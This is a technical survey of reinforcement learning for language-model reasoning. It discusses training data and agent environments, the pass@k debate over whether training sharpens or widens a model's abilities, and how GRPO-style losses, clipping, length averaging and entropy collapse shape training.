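This estimates $p(1-p)$, and the factor $K/(K-1)$ corrects for the underestimate of variance in small samples. Two successes in eight give $\frac{8}{7}\times0.25\times0.75\approx0.21$. The new problem enters the archive only if it scores higher than the one already in its place. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method worked better than both ordinary training and a curriculum of existing problems.

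In one original problem, fog covers 9 miles of a city every 256 minutes, and the task is to find how long it takes to cover 72 miles. The answer is $8\times256=2{,}048$ minutes. Changing the setting or adding an irrelevant sentence doesn't affect the answer, so those rewrites are fairly safe. Changing the mathematics is riskier because the model also has to supply the new answer. In one such version, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows "uniformly" to half that speed by the far side of the city. The recorded answer of 384 minutes is right if the speed falls steadily over time, but the answer is about 399 minutes if it falls steadily over distance.

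Röpke and colleagues argue that flawed problems get low scores and drop out, which holds when the policy never matches the recorded answer. But if the recorded answer is wrong and the policy gives it half the time, the problem gets the highest possible score, and training reinforces the mistake. To limit the damage, the team regularly replaces some entries with original problems and makes heavily rewritten ones less likely to be used for further rewrites. The original problems come from GSM-Symbolic, whose templates are based on GSM8K test questions, so GSM8K is no longer a clean test for a model trained on problems derived from them.

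### The supply of agent environments

Training an agent requires an environment rather than just a question and an answer. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* lists five parts of an environment: a task description, a system whose state the agent can change, tools for changing it, a verifier, and software that connects the model to the other parts. For a task about returning a purchase, the environment includes a shop's database, a written returns policy and a simulated customer. Lambert estimates that large runs now use about a million environments.

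Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes a collection of more than 365,000 tasks in a common format, which the company released in July 2026. About 198,000 involve software engineering, 137,600 involve search and 28,600 involve using a computer terminal. The largest source, SWE-smith, creates tasks by inserting bugs into working programs and keeping the bugs that make the programs' tests fail. About 11,000 of the tasks come from benchmarks or test splits, so training on the whole collection would make a model's scores on several common benchmarks unreliable.

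Developers can also generate environments or make existing ones harder. Prime Intellect made one appointment-booking task harder by setting a spending limit of $195, barring the agent from booking the same therapist twice, and enlarging the database from 26 entries to 97. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues generate research questions together with a local collection of web pages to search. Training on this collection instead of the live web cut search costs from $4,548 to $17.52 and waiting time per rollout from 186 seconds to 0.8. When tested on the live web, agents trained on the local collection scored 38.2 per cent, compared with 35.4 for those trained on the live web and 27.5 for the untrained model.

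Checking this many tasks by hand is impractical, so Prime Intellect automatically checks that each software task's tests fail on the unchanged code and pass after the official fix is applied. Repeated runs also catch tests that give inconsistent results. The share of tasks that passed these checks varied widely.

| Dataset | Original tasks | Tasks kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |
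| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |

The removals from SWE-rebench V2 included every task in some programming languages, because the setups for those languages were broken. The total of 365,000 still counts all of SWE-rebench V2's original tasks, so the number of validated tasks is smaller.

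These checks can't detect a test that rejects correct solutions other than the official one, because the official fix always passes its own tests. The policy's success rate can't distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one either, since the policy fails every attempt at both. OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model had not solved consistently and found that most were flawed. A trainer that gives extra rollouts to every unsolved problem may therefore use much of its compute on tasks that no correct answer can pass, unless someone has checked them first.

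## What must the model already be able to do before training starts?

A model must already solve some of its training problems on some attempts. The policy gradient averages over the model's own responses, so training can't directly reinforce a solution that never appears in the rollouts. But all problems train the same parameters, so training on one problem can make a solution to another appear for the first time.

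A language model can in principle produce any response, because it samples each token using a softmax, a function that gives every option a probability above zero. But a solution that needs ten unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 per cent, turns up about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, far more than any training run makes.

### What the earlier stages contribute

Pre-training makes good solutions common enough for reinforcement learning to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible texts of 20 tokens, and a policy that picked tokens at random would almost never write a correct argument. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch but chose from only a few hundred moves at a time. Pre-training also confines the policy, because a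 response that departs from familiar patterns is usually nonsense and gets no reward. Reinforcement learning therefore favours approaches the model already uses.

Developers can change what a model is able to do before reinforcement learning through supervised fine-tuning or an earlier stage called mid-training, which continues next-token training on selected text, such as mathematics or written-out reasoning. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Llama could learn from mostly wrong labels only after both. Fine-tuning on full reasoning also helped Llama learn from scarce or noisy rewards, while fine-tuning on the same prompts with only the final solutions did not. For graph puzzles, the team had to use models with 7 and 8 billion parameters because the smaller ones solved none in 16 attempts.

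### Same training, different models

Rahman and colleagues also trained three small models on eight science problems each and tested them on a harder set. By the time the training reward levelled off, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had gained 14.5 points, Qwen2.5-1.5B 6.4 and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct 1.8. The two Qwen models have the same architecture, but the Math model was trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics, so the difference comes from training data rather than model family. After training on eight mathematics problems, however, the plain Qwen model gained slightly more on MATH-500 than the Math model.

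In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, in the same way. Each received 200 steps of GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. On several tests, one model's scores rose while the other's fell.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
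|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 11.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| Science | 42.2% | 46.4% | 36.7% | 32.5% |
| ToolUse | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

In both comparisons, the models differed in instruction tuning as well as in family. The Qwen models were base models, while the Llama and Gemma models had already been instruction-tuned, so they had less to gain from learning to finish and format an answer.

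### The case that training only sharpens

If training only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, the untrained model should catch up given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this in mathematics, programming and questions about images by comparing base models with their trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models led at small $k$, but the base models caught up and then overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at $k=128$.

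The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training | Pass@256, training | Pass@1, test | Pass@256, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in test accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in coverage came later. By the end, the trained model solved about 43 fewer test problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of trained models until their entropy matched the base model's, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

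On AIME 2024, the trained model solved 19 of the 30 questions, and the base model solved all of those and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that every reasoning path in the trained model already exists in the base model. Their direct evidence for this is much more limited than the pass@k curves. They measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model and found them quite ordinary, but for only two problems.

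A loss of coverage is also unexpected in theory. With a KL penalty, the ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor, which can never lower pass@k on that problem. The losses must come from what this calculation leaves out, such as limited samples and how training on one problem changes the answers to others.

### The case that longer training widens coverage

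In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that earlier runs had been too short and too narrow for real exploration. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on many kinds of task, used dynamic sampling, and periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty so that the policy could keep changing. They reported that the trained model solved problems the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling. The starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not a raw base model.

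*The Invisible Leash* (Fang Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025; not the Wu of *Reasoning or Memorization?*) shares four authors with ProRL and reports a later, broader test. Both models got up to 16,384 attempts per question. The table shows five of the puzzle types.

| Task | Start, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest $k$ | Start, largest $k$ | ProRL, largest $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0.0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
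| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100.0% |
| BoxNet (moving boxes to targets) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100.0% | 88.0% |

The starting model solved all the dice problems when given 8,192 attempts. A test with only four attempts would have put it at 0 per cent before training and 82 per cent after, making the ability look new. On BoxNet, by contrast, the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested.

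Across all benchmarks, the second version of ProRL's model solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Losses outnumbered gains partly because the starting model had solved 2,563 questions and missed only 841, which left more to lose than to gain. The trained model lost about 7 per cent of the first group and gained about 6 per cent of the second. Still, two equally capable models would have gained and lost about the same number by chance, so the net loss is real. ProRL was right that coverage can grow, but on these tests it shrank more often.

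### What pass@k measures

At large $k$, pass@k depends almost entirely on problems the model rarely solves. A success rate of 0.1 per cent gives a pass@1024 of 64 per cent, and a rate of 1 per cent gives nearly 100 per cent. Pass@1024 therefore can't distinguish a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts from one that always solves it.

Failing every attempt doesn't prove inability either. If a model fails $n$ independent attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is

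$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which is 0.29 per cent for 1,024 attempts and 0.018 per cent for 16,384. To guard against such accidents of sampling, *What Outcome RL Buys* resamples the problems that only one model appeared to solve and reads the solutions.

Many attempts also produce lucky answers. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 64 per cent. To check for luck, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, with one further base-model case too unclear to judge. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is much harder.

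Judging soundness isn't simple, however. In one of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the model uses a valid method but makes two addition errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a stricter version of pass@k called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead at every $k$ up to 1,024 on AIME 2024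 and 2025. The difference was small on MATH-500 and the AMC, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

The judge is the weak point because it had to find the reasoning complete as well as accurate, so some sound but terse solutions may have failed. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, the base model's AIME solutions averaged 1,247 tokens, against 6,908 for the trained model.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. The final answer is a noisy check on the reasoning, and its Youden's J is positive as long as correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. If correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10 per cent of the time, and a fifth of the responses contain correct reasoning, the average advantages in a large group are $+1.46$ for correct reasoning and $-0.36$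 for flawed reasoning. But if no response contains correct reasoning, training has none to reinforce, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that training reweights what the model already does.

### Coverage can move either way

Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per question from Qwen and Gemma, before and after the 200 steps on mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1024 |
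|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1% | 97.8 → 96.6% | 81.3 → 82.7% | 94.8 → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5% | 90.0 → 83.3% | 24.4 → 27.8% | 80.0 → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0% | 76.7 → 83.3% | 18.1 → 20.5% | 66.7 → 60.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0% | 100.0 → 97.5% | 39.0 → 38.6% | 97.0 → 97.5% |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8% | 63.1 → 63.7% | 23.3 → 21.2% | 55.7 → 54.9% |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9% | 34.0 → 51.0% | 9.1 → 7.3% | 16.0 → 30.0% |

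Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons and rose for both models on BoxNet, which they had rarely solved before training. The AIME changes are too small to support firm conclusions. Qwen's coverage fell on AIME 2024 because of two questions that the base model had solved three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 attempts. Its coverage rose on AIME 2025 because of two other questions, which the trained model solved 24 times and once, respectively.

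Some changes on single questions are far too large to be chance. Gemma failed one BoxNet puzzle in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it 749 times afterwards. BoxNet was not in the training data, so this gain must have carried over from mathematics. Performance fell on a CodeContests problem in a second Qwen run, which added 5,000 programming problems to the training set. The base model had solved the problem, on summing the differences between pairs of numbers, in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but the trained model never solved it because every program it wrote was too slow. The reward for programming was the share of tests passed, so slow programs that passed the smaller tests may have received partial credit during training.

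Cheng and colleagues investigated the cause of such changes by comparing strategies on 240 questions from six benchmarks, with 16 responses per question from each Qwen model. A language model described the strategy in each response, then grouped the descriptions without access to labels showing which model had written each response. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

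By the same 95 per cent bound, the base model could use a strategy up to 17 per cent of the time and still not show it in 16 responses. A second batch of 16 base responses would also have contained some strategies missing from the first, and without that comparison it is unclear how much of the 12.7 per cent is due to training. One example suggests that the trained model was applying a familiar strategy to a different question. On a question about matching patterns, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. The base model had used binary search on another question in the same study.

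### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a model in two stages. For a problem $x$, the policy first chooses a strategy $z$ and then writes an answer $y$ using it:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

Reinforcement learning changes both stages, but the analysis concentrates on the choice. Suppose training has changed the probability of strategy $z$ on training problems $x_1,\dots,x_n$. On a new problem $x'$, the probability becomes

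$$\pi_t(z\mid x')\propto\pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and $c(x',x_i)$ measures how similar the two problems look to the model. If training doubles a strategy's probability on a problem with a similarity of 0.5, the strategy's weight on the new problem grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

If training continues to its limit, the model uses only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems, and their proportions relative to each other stay the same. For example, before training, a model might try algebra in 90 per cent of its attempts at a new problem, case analysis in 9.9 per cent and an invariant (a quantity that stays constant) in 0.1 per cent. In this example, case analysis and invariants work on the same training problems, and algebra works on fewer. The table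 shows how pass@1024 on the new problem changes if only one strategy works there and the model always carries it out correctly.

| The only strategy that works | Probability before | Probability after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Case analysis | 9.9% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Invariant | 0.1% | 1% | 64% | 100% |

The same reweighting produces forgetting in the first row, transfer in the second and wider coverage in the third, without creating any new strategies. Imitation does more damage in this account, because fine-tuning supports only the strategies in the demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning supports every strategy that works. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on solutions from a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen on 10. Some of that decline was probably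 due to lost formatting, because both models scored 0.0 on a yes-or-no test, where guessing would have got many answers right.

The mathematics depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that all problems share a finite list of strategies fixed in advance, and that the model can learn to answer every training problem perfectly. It also assumes that the features the model uses to compare problems never change, and that the training problems don't overlap in those features. Updates are assumed to be infinitely small and to follow the exact gradient, with a KL penalty that shrinks towards zero. The coverage result further assumes that a response succeeds whenever its strategy is valid, so it leaves out any improvement in execution.

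Two of these assumptions matter to the dispute. A fixed list rules out new strategies, so the model can show that reweighting is enough to widen coverage, but not that nothing else happened. An exact gradient reinforces even a strategy with a probability of one in a trillion, which real training would almost certainly never sample.

### Absent or merely rare

Whether a strategy counts as rare or absent depends on how many times the model attempts the problem. Cheng and colleagues sampled about 34 rollouts per training problem. A solution with a probability of 0.1 per cent per attempt appears in 34 rollouts only about 3 per cent of the time, so pass@1024 will often find it when training on that problem would not.

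Yue and colleagues have shown that common recipes often make models more reliable but reduce their coverage, especially in mathematics. This does not prove that training never goes further, and the BoxNet results count against any general rule. The ProRL work and Cheng and colleagues have shown that training can make a task practical when the starting model almost never succeeded at it. The starting model may already have had the strategy, though, and sampling alone cannot rule that out, since even 16,384 failures are consistent with a success rate of about one in 5,500. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) describes work in which trained models could recombine skills they had learned but remained weak on tasks that needed a different kind of approach.

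For someone who gets one answer per question, going from almost never to 88 per cent on graph colouring is in practice a new ability. Lost coverage matters more to someone who can check thousands of attempts, as in a search for a formal proof. Developers who need solutions their model never samples can add easier problems or change the starting point. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every $k$. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, using the same Qwen model and dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8 per cent against 36.0), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9 per cent against 55.2).

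## How should rewards be turned into updates without collapsing the model?

The checker judges a whole response, but an update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. The loss function connects the two, and small choices in it can decide whether a long run keeps improving, stalls or ends in gibberish. Written out in full, GRPO maximises the average over prompts of

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big].$$

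Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance-sampling ratio for token $t$ of response $i$ (the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled), $A_i$ is the response's advantage, and $\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}$ is the distance from the reference model at that position. The two fractions in front average the terms first over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each response and then over the $G$ responses in the group.

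### What clipping does to a single token

Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because every ratio is still 1. It matters in later updates, and many runs make 16 updates per batch of rollouts. The table shows what happens to one token when $\varepsilon=0.2$.

| Advantage | Ratio | Value in the loss | Push on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
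| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

In the second and fourth rows, the token's probability has already moved more than 20 per cent in the intended direction, so the update stops pushing it. In the last row, a token from a wrong answer has become three times as likely, so the penalty also triples, and it has no upper limit. In the third row, a token from a correct answer has become half as likely, yet the update pushes it back up only half as hard. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) argues that this is the wrong way round, because tokens that have already gained get more weight than those lagging behind.

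Clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability, so it mainly restricts rare tokens. In an example from *DAPO*, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports this problem with words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which mark where a model re-examines its work and were rare in the base model. When such a word appeared in a successful answer, its probability jumped at the first update, and clipping then excluded it from the remaining updates.

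DAPO addresses this by raising only the upper limit, from 0.2 to 0.28. A token whose probability rose by the maximum allowed in every batch would need 22 batches to go from 1 to 50 per cent under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The team left the lower limit unchanged because widening it would let updates push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. When they added the parts of the recipe one at a time, this change raised the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38 per cent.

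MiniMax found a wider limit less effective in its own setup and introduced CISPO, which caps the weight instead of dropping the token. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\mathrm{sg}\big(\hat\rho_{i,t}\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}),$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the ratio after capping and sg means that the algorithm treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. With a cap of 2, a token in a correct answer whose ratio has reached 3 still gets a push of 2, where GRPO would give it none. Training Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's data, the team matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. The price is a slightly biased gradient and no brake. CISPO limits the force of each push but never stops pushing, however far the token has already moved. MiniMax kept the method for its later models, as *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes, and *Scaling Self-Play with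 Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison in which it reached the highest asymptote of recent losses.

### Clipping whole responses

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, think the fault lies in the token ratios themselves. Importance sampling corrects a distribution by averaging over many reweighted samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. In their view, a ratio computed from one sample corrects nothing and only adds noise, which builds up over long responses. Their method, GSPO, uses a single ratio for the whole response,

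$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that sampled it. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and GSPO clips it to between 0.9997 and 1.0004.

The band applies to an average over tokens, so it is less restrictive than it looks. For a response of 1,000 tokens, it lets the probability of the whole response rise by up to 49 per cent ($1.0004^{1000}\approx1.49$). If five tokens of a correct response double in probability and the others stay the same, the ratio is $2^{5/1000}\approx1.0035$, which is outside the band, so GSPO ignores all 1,000 tokens, whereas GRPO would ignore only those five.

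In an experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to noise in GRPO's token-level updates. But *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested the same model with a version of GSPO that kept the clipping but removed the importance weights, and its training curves mostly overlapped with those of standard GSPO. This preliminary evidence suggests that GSPO works because it discards responses that have drifted too far, and that the reweighting adds little. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit, and computes its ratios over segments instead.

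### How a long wrong answer escapes punishment

GRPO's averaging also affects how much a model writes. Suppose a group has two correct answers, of 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong ones, of 500 and 5,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. GRPO uses sample averaging, which gives every response the same total weight, split evenly among its tokens. Prompt averaging gives equal weight to every token in a prompt's group. Token averaging gives equal weight to every token in the whole batch, so prompts with long answers count for more. With only one prompt, prompt averaging and token averaging are the same.

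| Method | Penalty per token, 500-token answer | Penalty per token, 5,000-token answer | Total, 500-token answer | Total, 5,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample averaging | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prompt or token averaging | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.0625 | 0.625 |
| Dr. GRPO, constant of 10,000 | 0.0000125 | 0.0000125 | 0.00625 | 0.0625 |

Under sample averaging, each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty. Long wrong answers therefore get a weaker penalty per token than short ones, while short correct answers get a stronger reward per token than long ones.

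Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by each response's length. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which is why the advantages used for the table's last row are ±0.5. The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both losses. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, response length levelled off, wrong answers were much shorter, and accuracy was about the same. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise found that sample averaging left a small Qwen3 model's wrong answers much longer than its right ones.

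This bias may explain some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses throughout training. Its reward did not favour length, but its loss did, at least in wrong answers. Some of the growth may still have been useful reasoning, since accuracy rose with it. The bias also occurs outside GRPO. PPO's formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked did.

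Prompt and token averaging remove the difference per token but make the long wrong answer count ten times as much in total. DAPO gave long answers this extra weight because the longest ones were often repetitive gibberish that sample averaging barely penalised. Switching from sample averaging added only 1 point on AIME, but DAPO kept the change because it made training steadier and the growth in answer length healthier.

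Changing the divisor also changes the size of the whole gradient. Removing the length from the divisor can increase the loss by a factor of 1,000 to 30,000, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Adam, the usual optimiser, cancels most such changes because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size plus a tiny constant. But the constant is often $10^{-8}$, and most of MiniMax-M1's gradients were below $10^{-14}$. With gradients that small, the constant shrinks each step to less than a millionth of its normal size, so MiniMax lowered it to $10^{-15}$.

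### Dividing by the standard deviation

The objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, with large groups, this division amounts to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the success rate $p$. Each question is then weighted by the slope of that function, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 10 at 1 and 99 per cent.

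*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, concludes that GRPO "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided". That is true of single rollouts but not of whole groups. In a group of eight with one success, the success has an advantage of 2.65, but the average size of the eight advantages is 0.66, compared with 1 for an even split. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the averages would be 0.22 and 0.5. The division narrows the relative gap between lopsided and even groups, but even groups still have the larger average. Whether that is a fault depends on the aim. A developer who wants progress on hard problems may welcome the extra weight at a 1 per cent success rate, but GRPO gives the same extra weight at 99 per cent, where there is little left to learn.

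Dividing by the standard deviation does more harm when the reward has small components. Suppose all eight answers are correct, and one loses 0.1 for being slightly too long. The standard deviation is then only 0.033, so that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. DAPO avoids this case because its dynamic sampling discards groups in which every answer is correct.

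### Why entropy collapses

Raising the probability of a token that was already likely lowers entropy, and raising an unlikely one increases it. Take a position where the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50. Each token has a logit, the score that the softmax turns into a probability. Adding 0.5 to the likely token's logit lowers entropy to 0.39, and adding 0.5 to the other's raises it to 0.60. In general, for a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits,

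$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi_\theta,\ \Delta z\big),$$

where the covariance is over the tokens the model might choose. Policy gradients raise the logits of tokens with positive advantages, so entropy falls whenever the model's favourite tokens are also the ones that earn reward. In a competent model they usually are. The fall also feeds itself, because a policy that seldom samples alternatives seldom finds out that one of them works.

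Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this in 11 base models from four families, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73 per cent of the loss in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Within each run, accuracy $R$ closely followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

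with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model and the data. If $a$ is 10 points and $b$ is 60, accuracy is 41.8 per cent at an entropy of 0.6 and 47.8 per cent at 0.2, and it can't pass 50 per cent, because entropy can't fall below zero. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy trades entropy for reward and stops improving when it has none left to spend.

The curve describes how entropy and accuracy move together during a run, but it doesn't show that preserving entropy would raise accuracy. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two Qwen2.5 models with six different losses and found no consistent relation between a loss's entropy and its accuracy. One loss, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the models scored 61 and 71 per cent on MATH-500. They ran each setting only once, so the exact rankings mean little, but GTPO's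 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that low entropy alone ruins a model.

Yu and colleagues' explanation is that entropy combines good and bad kinds of variety in one number. Suppose a model gives eight equally likely answers to a question, four correct and four wrong, so the entropy over whole answers is $\ln 8\approx2.08$. If training removes the wrong answers, entropy falls to $\ln4\approx1.39$. If it removes three correct answers and one wrong one, entropy also falls to 1.39, but accuracy drops to 25 per cent. In all 12 trained models they compared, token entropy was higher in failed responses than in successful ones, so much of the variety that training removes may be among wrong responses. But the models they could assess had also lost some of their distinct correct strategies, which average entropy would not reveal.

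### Keeping entropy up

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of $H$ to the objective. The bonus rewards uncertainty at every position, including the middle of a word, where only one continuation makes sense. Cui and colleagues found simple versions of it ineffective. Sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

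Clipping is a more useful way to control entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) found that removing the upper clipping limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it, which supports DAPO's decision to widen only the upper limit. The paper concludes that well-chosen limits can prevent collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

Cui and colleagues targeted the few tokens with the highest covariance, which cause most of the loss of entropy. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. The *Recipe* documentation for verl, the training software they used, lists the scores for Qwen2.5-32B.

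| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 45.8% |
| Wider upper limit | 35.6% | 22.3% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 52.2% |

All three methods beat plain GRPO, so some aspect of restraining the updates that reduce entropy most helps, at least in this model. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, KL-Cov had the best average at 7 billion parameters and Clip-Cov had the best at 3 billion, but the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run failed completely.

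### Dropping the KL penalty

A KL penalty also helps preserve entropy, because it keeps the policy close to a reference model whose entropy is still high. Yet DAPO, Dr. GRPO and CISPO all omit it. DAPO argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Omitting the penalty also saves the memory and compute needed to run the reference model on every rollout.

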